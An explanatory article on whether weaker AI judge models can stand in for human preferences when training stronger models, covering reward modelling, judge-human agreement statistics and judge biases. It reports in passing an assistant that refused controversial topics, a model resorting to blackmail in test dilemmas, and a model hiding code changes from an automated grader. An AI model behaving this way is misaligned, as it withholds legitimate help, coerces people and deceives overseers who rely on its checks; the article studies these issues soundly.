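# Can a weaker AI judge stand in for human values when it trains a stronger model?

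## How a judge model's preferences become training

Large language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers first train a model on a vast body of writing. It can then continue almost any document, but it isn't reliably helpful, truthful or safe, so developers train it further in a phase called post-training. Some answers are easy to score because a program can check whether a sum is right or code passes its tests, but no program can check whether a summary is fair or a condolence letter is kind. For tasks like these, developers collect comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. They then train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones more often.

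Training a model on people's comparisons of answers is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When a language model replaces the people, it is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), or AI feedback for short. The model that compares or scores the answers is the judge. The model being trained is the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the next action.

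In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a study from Google, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated that labels from a model cost less than a tenth as much as labels from people. They could also pick a judge much larger than their policy. A laboratory training its best model can't do this, because any judge it uses will be at best about as capable as the policy. It is then unclear whether the judge's verdicts can still stand in for what people value.

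### From verdicts to scores

One comparison yields one preference label: a record that answer $y_1$ to prompt $x$ beat answer $y_2$. Labels like this are awkward to train on directly, since they cover only the pairs somebody compared, and the policy will go on to write answers nobody has compared with anything. So developers fit a reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number for any answer. The link between numbers and verdicts is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

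$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\succ$ means "preferred to", $P$ is the probability of that preference, and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change it.

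Fitting adjusts the reward model until its probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Let $\Delta$ be the gap $r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$ and $p$ be the label, which is 1 for an unqualified verdict in favour of $y_1$ and might be 0.6 for a tentative one. Fitting minimises the average of $-p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$ over all pairs.

Systematic errors in the labels distort this fit more seriously than random ones. Suppose everyone would prefer $y_1$, but one label in five is wrong at random. With enough labels, the fit settles on a gap of $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, about 1.4 points, in favour of $y_1$. The random errors shrink the gap but don't change the order. If a judge instead prefers the wrong answer whenever it sounds confident, the error is systematic. The fit then ranks confident wrong answers above correct ones, and collecting more labels from the same judge only reinforces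 that ranking.

### From scores to a policy

In the reinforcement learning stage the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. Developers also charge it for drifting from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

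Here $\pi$ is the policy, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it answers prompt $x$ with $y$. $D$ is the set of training prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts from $D$ and, in the first term, over the policy's own answers to them. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for diverging. At $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that is ten times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.23 points of reward.

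The penalty exists because the reward model has seen only answers like the starting model's, and its scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from them. How much protection the penalty gives depends on $\beta$. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If two answers are equally good and equally likely at the start, but the judge's labels have led the reward model to score one of them half a point too high, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy makes that answer $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely as the other. Real training stops well before that optimum but moves towards it, which is why a small systematic error in the labels can become a conspicuous habit in the policy. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, uses the same mathematical relationship to train the policy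 directly on the preference labels, without a separate reward model.

### Where the judge comes in

Neither formula depends on who made the comparison. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that a judge model can either label pairs for a reward model to learn from or supply the reward itself while the policy trains.

In this example, the policy is asked to summarise a long post by someone whose flatmate has stopped paying rent. It writes two summaries. Summary A is plain and accurate. Summary B reads better but mentions a new lease that isn't in the post. The procedure below is the one Lee and colleagues used, but the numbers are invented.

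On the labelling route, the judge receives instructions, the post, both summaries, and a closing phrase such as "Preferred Response=". A program then reads the probabilities that the judge gives to "1" and "2" as the next piece of text. Judges, especially smaller ones, tend to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, so the program runs the comparison in both orders and averages the results. If summary A gets 0.8 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, the program stores a label of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. On its own, this label pulls the reward model towards scoring A about 0.85 points above B. The judge is not used after labelling, so when the policy later writes summary C, the reward model scores it using what it learned from thousands of stored labels about other summaries.

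On the direct route, the judge rates one summary at a time from 1 to 10 instead of comparing a pair. The program again uses the judge's probabilities, here to weight the possible scores. If the judge gives a probability of 0.2 to a six, 0.5 to a seven and 0.3 to an eight, the weighted score is 7.1, which becomes about 0.36 on a scale from −1 to 1. That number replaces $r(x,y)$ in the training objective, and the judge must score every answer the policy writes.

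The labelling route runs the judge only once per pair, so a laboratory can use a large one. But the reward model learns from the starting policy's answers and goes stale as the policy changes. Direct scoring avoids the staleness, and human raters in Lee and colleagues' experiments somewhat preferred its results, but the judge has to run throughout training. To save computation, Lee and colleagues used the smallest model in the family as the judge. The need to save computation can therefore be enough to push a developer towards a less capable judge, even when a better one exists. At research scale, judging can still be cheap. In *Autorubric* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored answers against checklists of about seven criteria per prompt, and the judging for 50 training steps cost about $12.

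### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic were the first to train a model this way, in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted to make an assistant harmless without asking people to label harmful answers.

The researchers first had a model answer hostile prompts, criticise its own answers against a written principle, and rewrite them. They then trained a second model on the rewrites. This model wrote two answers to each hostile prompt, and a judge, usually a plain pretrained model, compared them. The judge received the conversation, the answers as options A and B, and one principle drawn at random from a set of sixteen. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". The judge's probabilities for A and B became the label. The researchers trained one reward model on 182,831 of these harmlessness labels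 and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, so people still supplied a good part of the signal, though they no longer labelled harm.

The AI judges of the time did not quite match reward models trained on human labels. On 438 test comparisons, pretrained models did better when they reasoned step by step before choosing, and the trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) would catch up. According to Bai and colleagues, supervision by AI could keep working for more powerful systems if the supervisor stayed aligned with what its developers intended and if its capability grew in proportion to that of the model it supervised, a condition that a weak judge fails by definition.

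### The chain of substitutes

The policy is trained on human values only indirectly. A rater's choice between two answers stands in for what people value, the judge model predicts that choice, and the reward model's score approximates the judge's prediction. The policy's behavior then depends on that score.

A rater's choice between two replies captures only a small part of what someone wants. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) separates a user's immediate request from the goal behind it, from standards the user would never think to mention, and from the user's long-term wellbeing. Someone who asks for a bug fix wants the whole program to work, and probably wants it to stay in the same programming language. A rater can see whether the bug is gone but has to guess at much of the rest. The wording of the rater's instructions also matters. When Anthropic asked its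 early crowdworkers to pick the more harmless reply, they rewarded evasive ones, and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss anything controversial. For later evaluations, the company made a simple change to the instructions, telling workers to prefer replies that engaged and explained themselves.

A judge model that replaces a human rater has to predict the verdict the rater would have given. It can miss flaws that a person would notice, and it can be swayed by features that should not matter, such as the order of the answers. Lee and colleagues' largest judge matched the human label on 78% of summary pairs, and their smallest on under 63%. On questions of harm, Constitutional AI replaced human raters entirely with a judge that followed sixteen written principles. For any value those principles left out, the judge's verdict depended on what it had learned from its pretraining text.

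The reward model also loses information when it compresses the judge's verdicts. When Bai and colleagues let their judge reason first, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1. Policies trained on those labels drifted towards extreme responses, so the team clamped every probability to between 40% and 60%, which discarded most of the judge's stated confidence. A bigger worry is that the reward model may not cover some kinds of situation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving, such as by resorting to blackmail, in fictional dilemmas where the model acts on its own with software tools. Nearly all of the Claude 4 models' alignment data had been ordinary chat. When the team used a prompted judge to select about 10,000 good transcripts for further training, the misbehaviour rate fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting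 by the score of the company's reward model worked even less well, which Kutasov and colleagues attribute to poor calibration about appropriate behaviour in such settings. The experiment tested the selection of training examples and involved no reinforcement learning, but a reward model that cannot rank some kinds of answer will be no better at rewarding them.

Finally, the policy learns whatever raises the score. Bai and colleagues found that policies trained for too long became overly harsh, or added phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts. This is over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls. More recently, Anthropic's model report for Claude Sonnet 5.5 (2026) mentions training exercises in which Claude hid code changes from the automated grader so that the work would pass.

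Having the judge score answers directly removes the reward model but doesn't reduce the other losses. It also exposes the policy directly to the judge's own blind spots throughout training.

### What "weaker" can mean

Researchers call a judge weaker than a policy for at least four reasons: it has fewer parameters, it comes from an earlier generation, it answers without reasoning step by step, or it is worse at the task. A model can easily be weaker by one of these measures and stronger by another. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, compares a new base model of 284 billion parameters with an older one of 671 billion. The smaller model scores higher on most of the tests, including MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning (68.3 against 65.5). It scores lower on MATH, a set of competition problems (57.4 against 60.5), so whether it would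 be the weaker judge depends on what it has to judge.

Reasoning also complicates the distinction between a weaker judge and a stronger model, because the same model can judge better or worse depending on how long it reasons before giving a verdict. If one model serves as both policy and judge, but reasons at length only as the policy, its capabilities in the two roles may differ considerably.

A judge is weak, in the sense that matters for trusting its labels, if it does worse than the policy at the tasks whose answers it judges. Size and age are only clues to this. A weak judge may still judge well, because spotting a flaw is sometimes far easier than producing flawless work, but how much this helps has to be tested experimentally. If training works, a frozen judge that starts out equal to the policy will be weaker than the policy by the end.

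### What laboratories disclose

For tasks that no program can check, *DeepSeek-V4* describes replacing conventional reward models with the policy, the model being trained, which scores answers against written rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves the model's judging and answering together, so the judge and the policy stay equal throughout training. DeepSeek reports superior performance from this method with only a small set of human annotations. However, the model will tend to miss mistakes that come from gaps in its own knowledge, and only the rubrics and those few annotations tie its scores to anything outside it.

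In academic work, too, the judge and the model it trains are often close in strength. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes SSR-Zero, a 2025 translation system in which one pretrained model alternates between translating and judging. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a judge built on Qwen-3-8B trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of nearly the same size from an older generation.

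Anthropic at least sometimes uses an older model's judgments to train a newer one. In its January 2026 announcement of a new constitution for Claude, Anthropic wrote that Claude uses the document to produce, among other things, rankings of possible responses, which can help train future versions. If each version improves on the last, those rankings come from a less capable model than the one that learns from them. Anthropic does not say this in the announcement or compare the two models. In its autumn 2026 summaries of how it trained Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic mentions synthetic data from other models and the aim of matching the constitution's values, but does not name a judge.

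OpenAI's use of judge models is even harder to determine. Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), reported the company's statement that Astra was its first model for which other models had a significant role in supervising training. The commentator M.G. Siegler relays a report that OpenAI's Aidan Clark spoke of "earlier models". Supervising could mean judging answers or watching the training run for faults, and neither report specifies which. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists grading during reinforcement learning among the things that improved the model's alignment, but its section on data and training does not identify the grader. An outsider can infer that older models probably had some role in training Astra, but neither OpenAI's reported remarks nor the system card says whether those models judged its answers or how much worse they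 were at the tasks.

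## Measuring agreement between judges and human raters

Before training starts, a developer can compare a judge with human raters by giving both the same pairs of answers and counting how often they choose the same one. Deciding how much agreement is enough is harder than measuring it, because people also disagree with each other, sometimes for bad reasons.

### Running the comparison

The pairs should be a random sample of the policy's own answers to its training prompts. Several people, ideally three or more, then give a verdict on every pair without seeing each other's choices or the judge's. *Tiny Moves* (2026), a study of hypothesis refinement with language models, hid these choices from its raters in the same way. It also gave them the exact prompt that the judge received, so different instructions could not explain any disagreement.

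The judge sees each pair in both orders, as it does when labelling for training. The developer records a verdict if the judge picks the same answer both times and a tie if it switches. Current models still switch fairly often on some questions. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 compared research ideas. When the order changed, GPT-5.6 Sol kept at least 89% of its verdicts on novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness, and Opus 4.8 kept at least 80%. On significance and clarity, Opus 4.8 kept only 72% to 76%.

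The precision of a measured agreement rate depends on the number of pairs. For a rate of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 points in either direction with 500 pairs. With 50 pairs it is about 11 points, which is larger than the gap between most of the judges a developer would want to compare.

### Correcting for chance

The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which the judge and a rater give the same verdict. Its zero point is awkward, since two people tossing coins would agree on half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa rescales the rate so that luck scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1:

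$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate that chance would produce, given how often each side uses each label. On balanced pairs, the judge and the rater each choose answer A half the time. By chance they both choose A in 25% of cases and both choose B in another 25%, so $p_e$ is 0.5. An agreement rate of 80% then gives a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

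The correction matters more when one label dominates. Suppose a judge and a rater each mark single replies as safe or unsafe, and both mark 90% of them safe. Chance agreement is then 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82, so the same 80% agreement rate gives a kappa of about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) points out that the same thing happens in comparisons between two models when one of them nearly always wins.

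Kappa compares two raters at a time, while Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and allows for missing ratings. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so its values mean much the same as kappa's. For ratings on a scale, the ordinal version of alpha counts a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa does the same for two raters.

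### Two early benchmarks

People still quote the agreement figure for AI judges from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wrote 80 two-part questions, called MT-Bench, and collected answers from six models. 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

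Those percentages exclude every comparison in which either side declared a tie or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were reordered. For the first part of the questions, this leaves only 859 of 1,343 comparisons. With ties counted, agreement falls to 66% between GPT-4 and people, and to 63% between people. Dropping ties also makes an inconsistent judge look more reliable. On about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models, GPT-3.5 agreed with people 83% of the time without ties, close to GPT-4's 87%. With ties counted, agreement was 54% for GPT-3.5 and 64% for GPT-4. GPT-4 was also among the strongest models whose answers it judged, so its scores provide little evidence about weak judges.

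Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested judges, including smaller models, on a deliberately easy task. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and eleven language models, from 2 billion parameters up to GPT-4 Turbo, used reference answers to mark each response correct or incorrect. Individual human raters matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time, with a score of 0.96 on Scott's pi, a measure closely related to kappa.

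Only GPT-4 Turbo and two Llama models with 70 billion parameters came near that, with scores in the high 0.80s. Llama-3 8B agreed with people well over 80% of the time, but its pi was only 0.59. Mistral 7B's was 0.66. When judges could not tell whether an answer was right, they tended to mark it correct, and this happened more often with small judges. Longer instructions helped the best judges slightly and made the others worse. Some judges that agreed with people more than 90% of the time still gave a model a total score more than 10 points away from the human one.

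Mistral 7B still ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, and so did a program that only checked whether the reference answer appeared in the reply. Ranking models requires less accuracy than labelling pairs, because a judge that is equally lenient to every model leaves the order unchanged, and mistakes on single answers average out over 400 questions. A preference label rests on a single comparison, so a small judge's success at ranking models is weak evidence that its labels are good enough to train on.

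### Current judges

Among capable judges, agreement now depends heavily on the task. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 models score 1,994 answers against a reference answer. Three trained raters also scored each answer. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had six people check whether model replies broke written rules. In *NormasTCU* (2026), people and models graded the relevance of search results in Brazilian Portuguese. The table lists these studies alongside the research ideas from *Distill, Debate, Discover*.

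| Task | Measure | Between people | Between judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring answers against a reference (Han and colleagues) | kappa | 0.80 | up to 0.81 |
| Spotting broken rules (*EUDAIMONIA*) | kappa | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Grading search results (*NormasTCU*) | weighted kappa | 0.55 to 0.73 | 0.32 to 0.53 |
| Comparing research ideas, ties allowed (*Distill, Debate, Discover*) | agreement rate | 44% | 64% to 65% |

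The judges do best on tasks that already have a written answer or rule. Medicine has many such tasks, and *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found a median kappa of 0.78 between judges and experts across ten studies, ranging from 0.59 to 0.88. The unusual result in the table's last row comes mostly from ties. The two human raters directly contradicted each other on only 10% of research ideas, about as often as a judge contradicted a human, but they often disagreed about whether the ideas were tied.

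Open preferences are harder to predict. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) let users submit their own data and choose between two full analyses of it. On 500 of these pairs, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro each matched the user's vote 66% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *LLMAdBench* (2026) covered preferences about advertising inside model answers, with a tie as the third option, so guessing would give 33%. The best untrained judges matched 48% to 50% of human preferences.

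A judge's capability affects its agreement with human raters much more among the weakest models than among stronger ones. In Han and colleagues' test, Llama models with 1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had kappas of 0.01, 0.63, 0.73, 0.80 and 0.79. GPT-5's chat model had a kappa of 0.72, though it is far more capable than any of them. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on the older judges used in the original studies of three software engineering benchmarks. For ratings of how well a message explains the reason for a code change, GPT-4's alpha was 0.75 and the three newer models' alphas were between 0.60 and 0.64.

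This is mildly encouraging for anyone who has to rely on a less capable judge. A model can excel at mathematics and still be poor at predicting what a particular group of raters will say. But Han and colleagues always gave the judges the right answer, so their test doesn't show whether a judge can evaluate something it couldn't have worked out alone.

A low score can also come from the judge's instructions. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) had small open models rate the toxicity of shop chatbots' replies from 1 to 5. With a short rubric, Qwen 3.5 9B had an alpha of −0.40 against the average human rating, and Llama 3.1 8B, which had partly reversed the scale, had −0.54. The same models scored 0.76 and 0.64 when given the longer guideline that the human raters had used. The guideline gave mixed results for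 bias and personalisation, but giving a judge the raters' full guideline is worth trying before giving up on the judge.

### The ceiling set by human disagreement

A judge's agreement rate means little until someone knows how often people agree. Suppose that for every pair there is an underlying preference, the answer that most raters would choose if enough of them looked. Each rater picks it with probability $a$ and errs independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if they agree 75% of the time,

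$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.75, \qquad a \approx 0.85.$$

If a rater picks the underlying preference about 85% of the time, even a perfect judge, one that always picks it, would agree with that rater only about 85% of the time. More generally, a judge that is right with probability $j$ agrees with a rater who is right with probability $a$ at the rate $ja + (1-j)(1-a)$. If a developer measures 78% agreement and $a$ is 0.85, then $j$ is about 0.90, so the judge matches the underlying preference on roughly nine pairs in ten.

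The calculation assumes that every pair is equally difficult. If people instead always agreed on half the pairs and tossed coins on the other half, they would still agree 75% of the time overall, but even a perfect judge could agree with any one of them at most 75% of the time. Real pairs lie between these two cases, so the developer should treat 0.90 as an estimate that depends on the assumption about difficulty.

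Bias that the judge shares with the raters does more damage. Suppose that on one pair in ten, the judge and most raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, though the raters would change their minds if somebody pointed out the error. The measured rate is still 78% and the formula still gives 90%, but that 90% now includes the tenth of all pairs on which the judge and most raters are both wrong, so the judge picks the better answer on only 80% of pairs. No statistic computed from these verdicts can be used to detect this, because the human labels contain the same error.

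Comparisons between a judge's agreement with people and people's agreement with each other can also easily be unfair. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of people agrees, yet a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. A majority or an average is even easier to agree with, because it is less noisy than one person's verdict. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports a correlation of 0.78 between the average of three judges and the average of three people, against about 0.71 between individual people, but this doesn't show that the judges are better raters. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) found that its judges agreed with the human majority more than people agreed with each other, and rightly warned readers about the comparison.

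He and colleagues fixed the problem by holding out each rater in turn, scoring that person against the median of the remaining raters, and comparing the result with the judge's agreement with the panel. On code readability, the nine raters had an alpha of 0.23 among themselves and Mistral Large had 0.28 against their median, so the judge seemed to do better than the humans, but the held-out human scored 0.40. On how well messages described a code change, the held-out human scored 0.65 and the three frontier models scored between 0.45 and 0.54.

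GPT-4 Turbo appeared to outperform humans on code summaries that split the raters, where it agreed with the panel far better than a held-out human did. He et al. then replaced GPT-4 Turbo with a human whose ratings had played no part in choosing those summaries, and that human showed a similar lead. Selecting cases where certain raters disagreed guarantees that those raters will show low agreement on them.

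DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, propose keeping a judge if its agreement with experts is statistically indistinguishable from the experts' agreement with each other. They have not yet collected any expert ratings. As written, the rule would keep almost any judge if there were few enough ratings, because the sample would be too small to show a difference. A developer should decide in advance how large a shortfall in agreement is acceptable and then collect enough verdicts to detect it.

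### Do human labels deserve to be the standard?

Raters paid by the task have a reason to hurry, and may then mistake a confident tone for knowledge. *DSArena*'s voters were unpaid users looking at their own data, but their votes show that people can settle for good presentation. In 37 of the pairs, the three judges agreed that one report was more correct and the other had better charts. Each judge chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these pairs, while the users did so in 40.5%. In one pair, two judges said they favoured a report because it handled incomplete survival data properly, but the user preferred the other, which had stronger charts.

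The evidence is thin because it covers only 37 pairs and the judges themselves decided which reports were more correct. Still, Sun and colleagues offer a believable explanation, which is that users look for the main findings and don't audit the method. If the developer wants sound analysis, the judges are right to disagree with people in some cases, and a policy trained to match people's votes would learn to make charts.

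When a voter disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the voter GPT-4's explanation and asked them to reconsider. Voters called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Those voters may have missed something at first, or they may have given up a sound opinion because the explanation was fluent. The experiment had no independent answer key to distinguish between the two.

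Agreement also depends on which people the developer asks. On first-part questions, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the graduate students 85% of the time and with the paper's authors 92% of the time. The authors had written the questions, so their idea of a good answer may have matched the one in the judge's prompt. Han and colleagues required raters to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot of 350 tasks, and the kappa among their human raters was 0.80. Expertise alone does not guarantee agreement that high. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners who marked the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions reached an average weighted kappa of only 0.47.

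Three language models marking the same exam answers reached an agreement of 0.71. Results like this support the common argument that an AI judge may be more consistent than any one rater, and so a better guide to what people think overall. The argument is right about random error, because if raters are noisy and the judge is not, the judge can be closer to the underlying preference than they are, as the worked example allows.

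In the Thai exam, though, most of the models' lead in consistency over the examiners came from three answers on a point the regulations don't cover. Without those answers, the alphas were 0.79 for the models and 0.73 for the examiners. *NormasTCU* is stronger evidence against the reply. Its models agreed with each other at kappas of 0.63 to 0.91, though some of those pairs were the same model under two prompts. The lowest agreement between two humans was still higher than the agreement between any model and any human, which is the pattern a shared systematic error would produce.

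Adding judges doesn't necessarily help, because voting only removes errors that the judges don't share. In *LLMAdBench*, five of the eight judges agreed more with one another than with the other three, and a majority vote of all eight did worse than an 8-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences.

Han and colleagues found four judges that agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with each other. They leave open whether these judges are more reliable or are missing distinctions that people draw for good reasons. Comparing a judge with a held-out human rater is a better test, because it directly measures which of them better predicts the rest of the panel. In He and colleagues' benchmarks, none of the older judges or frontier models matched the held-out human overall.

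### What one number averages away

An overall agreement rate of 80% can hide a large gap between easy and hard pairs, such as 98% on the easy half and 62% on the hard half. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's agreement with people ran from 70% when the two models were about equally good to nearly 100% when one was far better. Preference labels for training often compare two answers from the same policy, which puts them nearer the 70% end. A developer who tests a judge on answers from a strong model and a weak one will get a high agreement rate that is a poor guide to how the judge will perform in training. *M-GATE* deliberately made its test harder by balancing the sample across good and bad scores, when most real outputs score near the top.

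The average can also hide whole categories of failure. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had three judges vote on how models responded to users showing signs of psychosis. Their majority vote had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, but kappa was 0.97 on whether the model failed to refer the user to help and only 0.34 on whether it embellished what the user had said. A policy trained on these verdicts would get good guidance about referrals but poor guidance about embellishment, where mistakes are dangerous if the user is delusional.

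The direction of the disagreements also matters, and an agreement rate doesn't show it. In the drug discovery study, Gemini 3.1 Pro differed from the human majority on the completeness of seven answers out of 30, and was stricter all seven times. If its errors were random, with either direction equally likely, the chance of all seven going the same way would be one in 64. A judge can have a high agreement rate and still have a bias like this, so developers should read the disagreements as well as count them.

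Finally, the agreement rate describes only the answers that people rated, which came from the policy before training. After a few thousand steps, the policy may produce kinds of answers that were rare or absent in the original 500 pairs. The only way to learn how well the judge handles them is to draw new pairs and have people rate those too.

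## Which human preferences judges miss

An agreement rate shows how often a judge differs from people, but not why. Suppose most raters choose the plain, accurate summary of the flatmate post, while the judge chooses the one with the invented lease. The judge may have missed that the post never mentions a lease, or it may have detected the error but given more weight to the smoother prose. The raters may also have split almost evenly, in which case the judge sided with a large minority.

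How to fix a judge that misses a human preference depends on the cause. If the judge fails to detect a feature that matters to people, it needs help or replacement. If it detects the feature but weighs it differently than people do, a modest number of human labels can correct the weighting. If people disagree with each other, changing the judge won't resolve the disagreement, and the developer has to decide whose verdict the label should record.

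### Noticing and weighing

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested separately whether judges notice an attribute of an answer and how much weight they give it. The researchers asked 21 language models, with between 0.8 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, which answer was better in each of 50,013 pairs from 17 public datasets. They also asked which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, warmth, detail and factual accuracy. They asked about each attribute in a separate query, once with the answers in each order, which took about 183 million queries. They kept a verdict on an attribute only if it was the same in both orders.

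Judges that disagreed about the winner still mostly agreed about the attributes. The researchers excluded two very small models with severe position bias. Any two of the remaining judges gave the same verdict on an attribute 85.9% of the time when they chose different winners, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same one. For one pair of replies about home workouts, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which was better, but all 19 found the second more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found the first more insightful.

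To estimate how much each attribute counted, the researchers fitted a formula to each judge's overall verdicts:

$$P(\text{judge } j \text{ prefers } A) \approx \sigma\Big(b_j + \sum_k w_{jk}\, d_{jk}\Big)$$

Here $d_{jk}$ is +1 if judge $j$ finds more of attribute $k$ in answer A, −1 if it finds more in B, and 0 if its verdict is unclear. The weight $w_{jk}$ is how much that attribute affects that judge's preference, $b_j$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the same function that turns reward gaps into probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers and a constant of zero, that one judge has a weight of 0.9 on specificity and 0.5 on insight. The first workout reply then scores 0.5 − 0.9, or −0.4, and the judge prefers it with a probability of 40%. A second judge that notices the same things but has the two weights swapped prefers it with a probability of 60%.

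The weights each judge actually gave to different qualities were stable, with a reliability of at least 0.91 between two halves of its verdicts. Between judges, the weights correlated at only 0.61. Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, while Gemma 4 31B, from the next generation, put following instructions above correctness.

Judges' perceptions are less alike than the figure of 85.9% suggests. When two judges chose different winners, only about 22% of the possible attribute comparisons had a consistent verdict from both. When Cao and colleagues counted "unclear" as a third verdict, judges agreed less about attributes than about winners, with a kappa of 0.43 against 0.49. Agreement was also poor on some of the attributes that matter most. Judges that chose different winners agreed 91.5% of the time about which answer was more harmful, but only 64.2% of the time about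 which was more factually accurate, where guessing would give about 50%. Judges seem to agree more about attributes they can assess from the text alone than about those that require outside knowledge.

Most of the study compares judges with one another. In a small human check, seven people looked at 21 cases on which the models had disagreed, and agreed on 92.8% of attribute comparisons but only 57.6% of overall winners. The researchers chose the cases, and two or three attributes for each, to make the differences easy to inspect, so the 92.8% figure probably overstates agreement.

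A developer can run the same test directly on a judge and its raters. For each pair of answers on which they disagree, both mark which answer is more accurate, which is warmer, and which has more of any other quality the raters cited as a reason. If the judge's markings differ from the raters', it has missed something. If they match, the judge and the raters disagree because they give these qualities different weight.

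The developer can also refit the weights to human labels and see whether agreement improves on new pairs. Cao and colleagues did this for all 21 judges, using the labels that came with each dataset. Most were human preferences, though some came from AI models or benchmark answer keys. Average agreement rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. Without one dataset that had obvious style differences, the gain was 4.0 points. On the three datasets where they varied the number of labels, the gains levelled off after 128 to 256 labels. Refitting therefore needs few labels, but 28% of the verdicts still disagreed with the labels afterwards. Some of the remaining disagreement is noise, and some arises because one set of weights can't suit every prompt. The rest probably comes from things the judges failed to notice.

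### Position, length, style and self-preference

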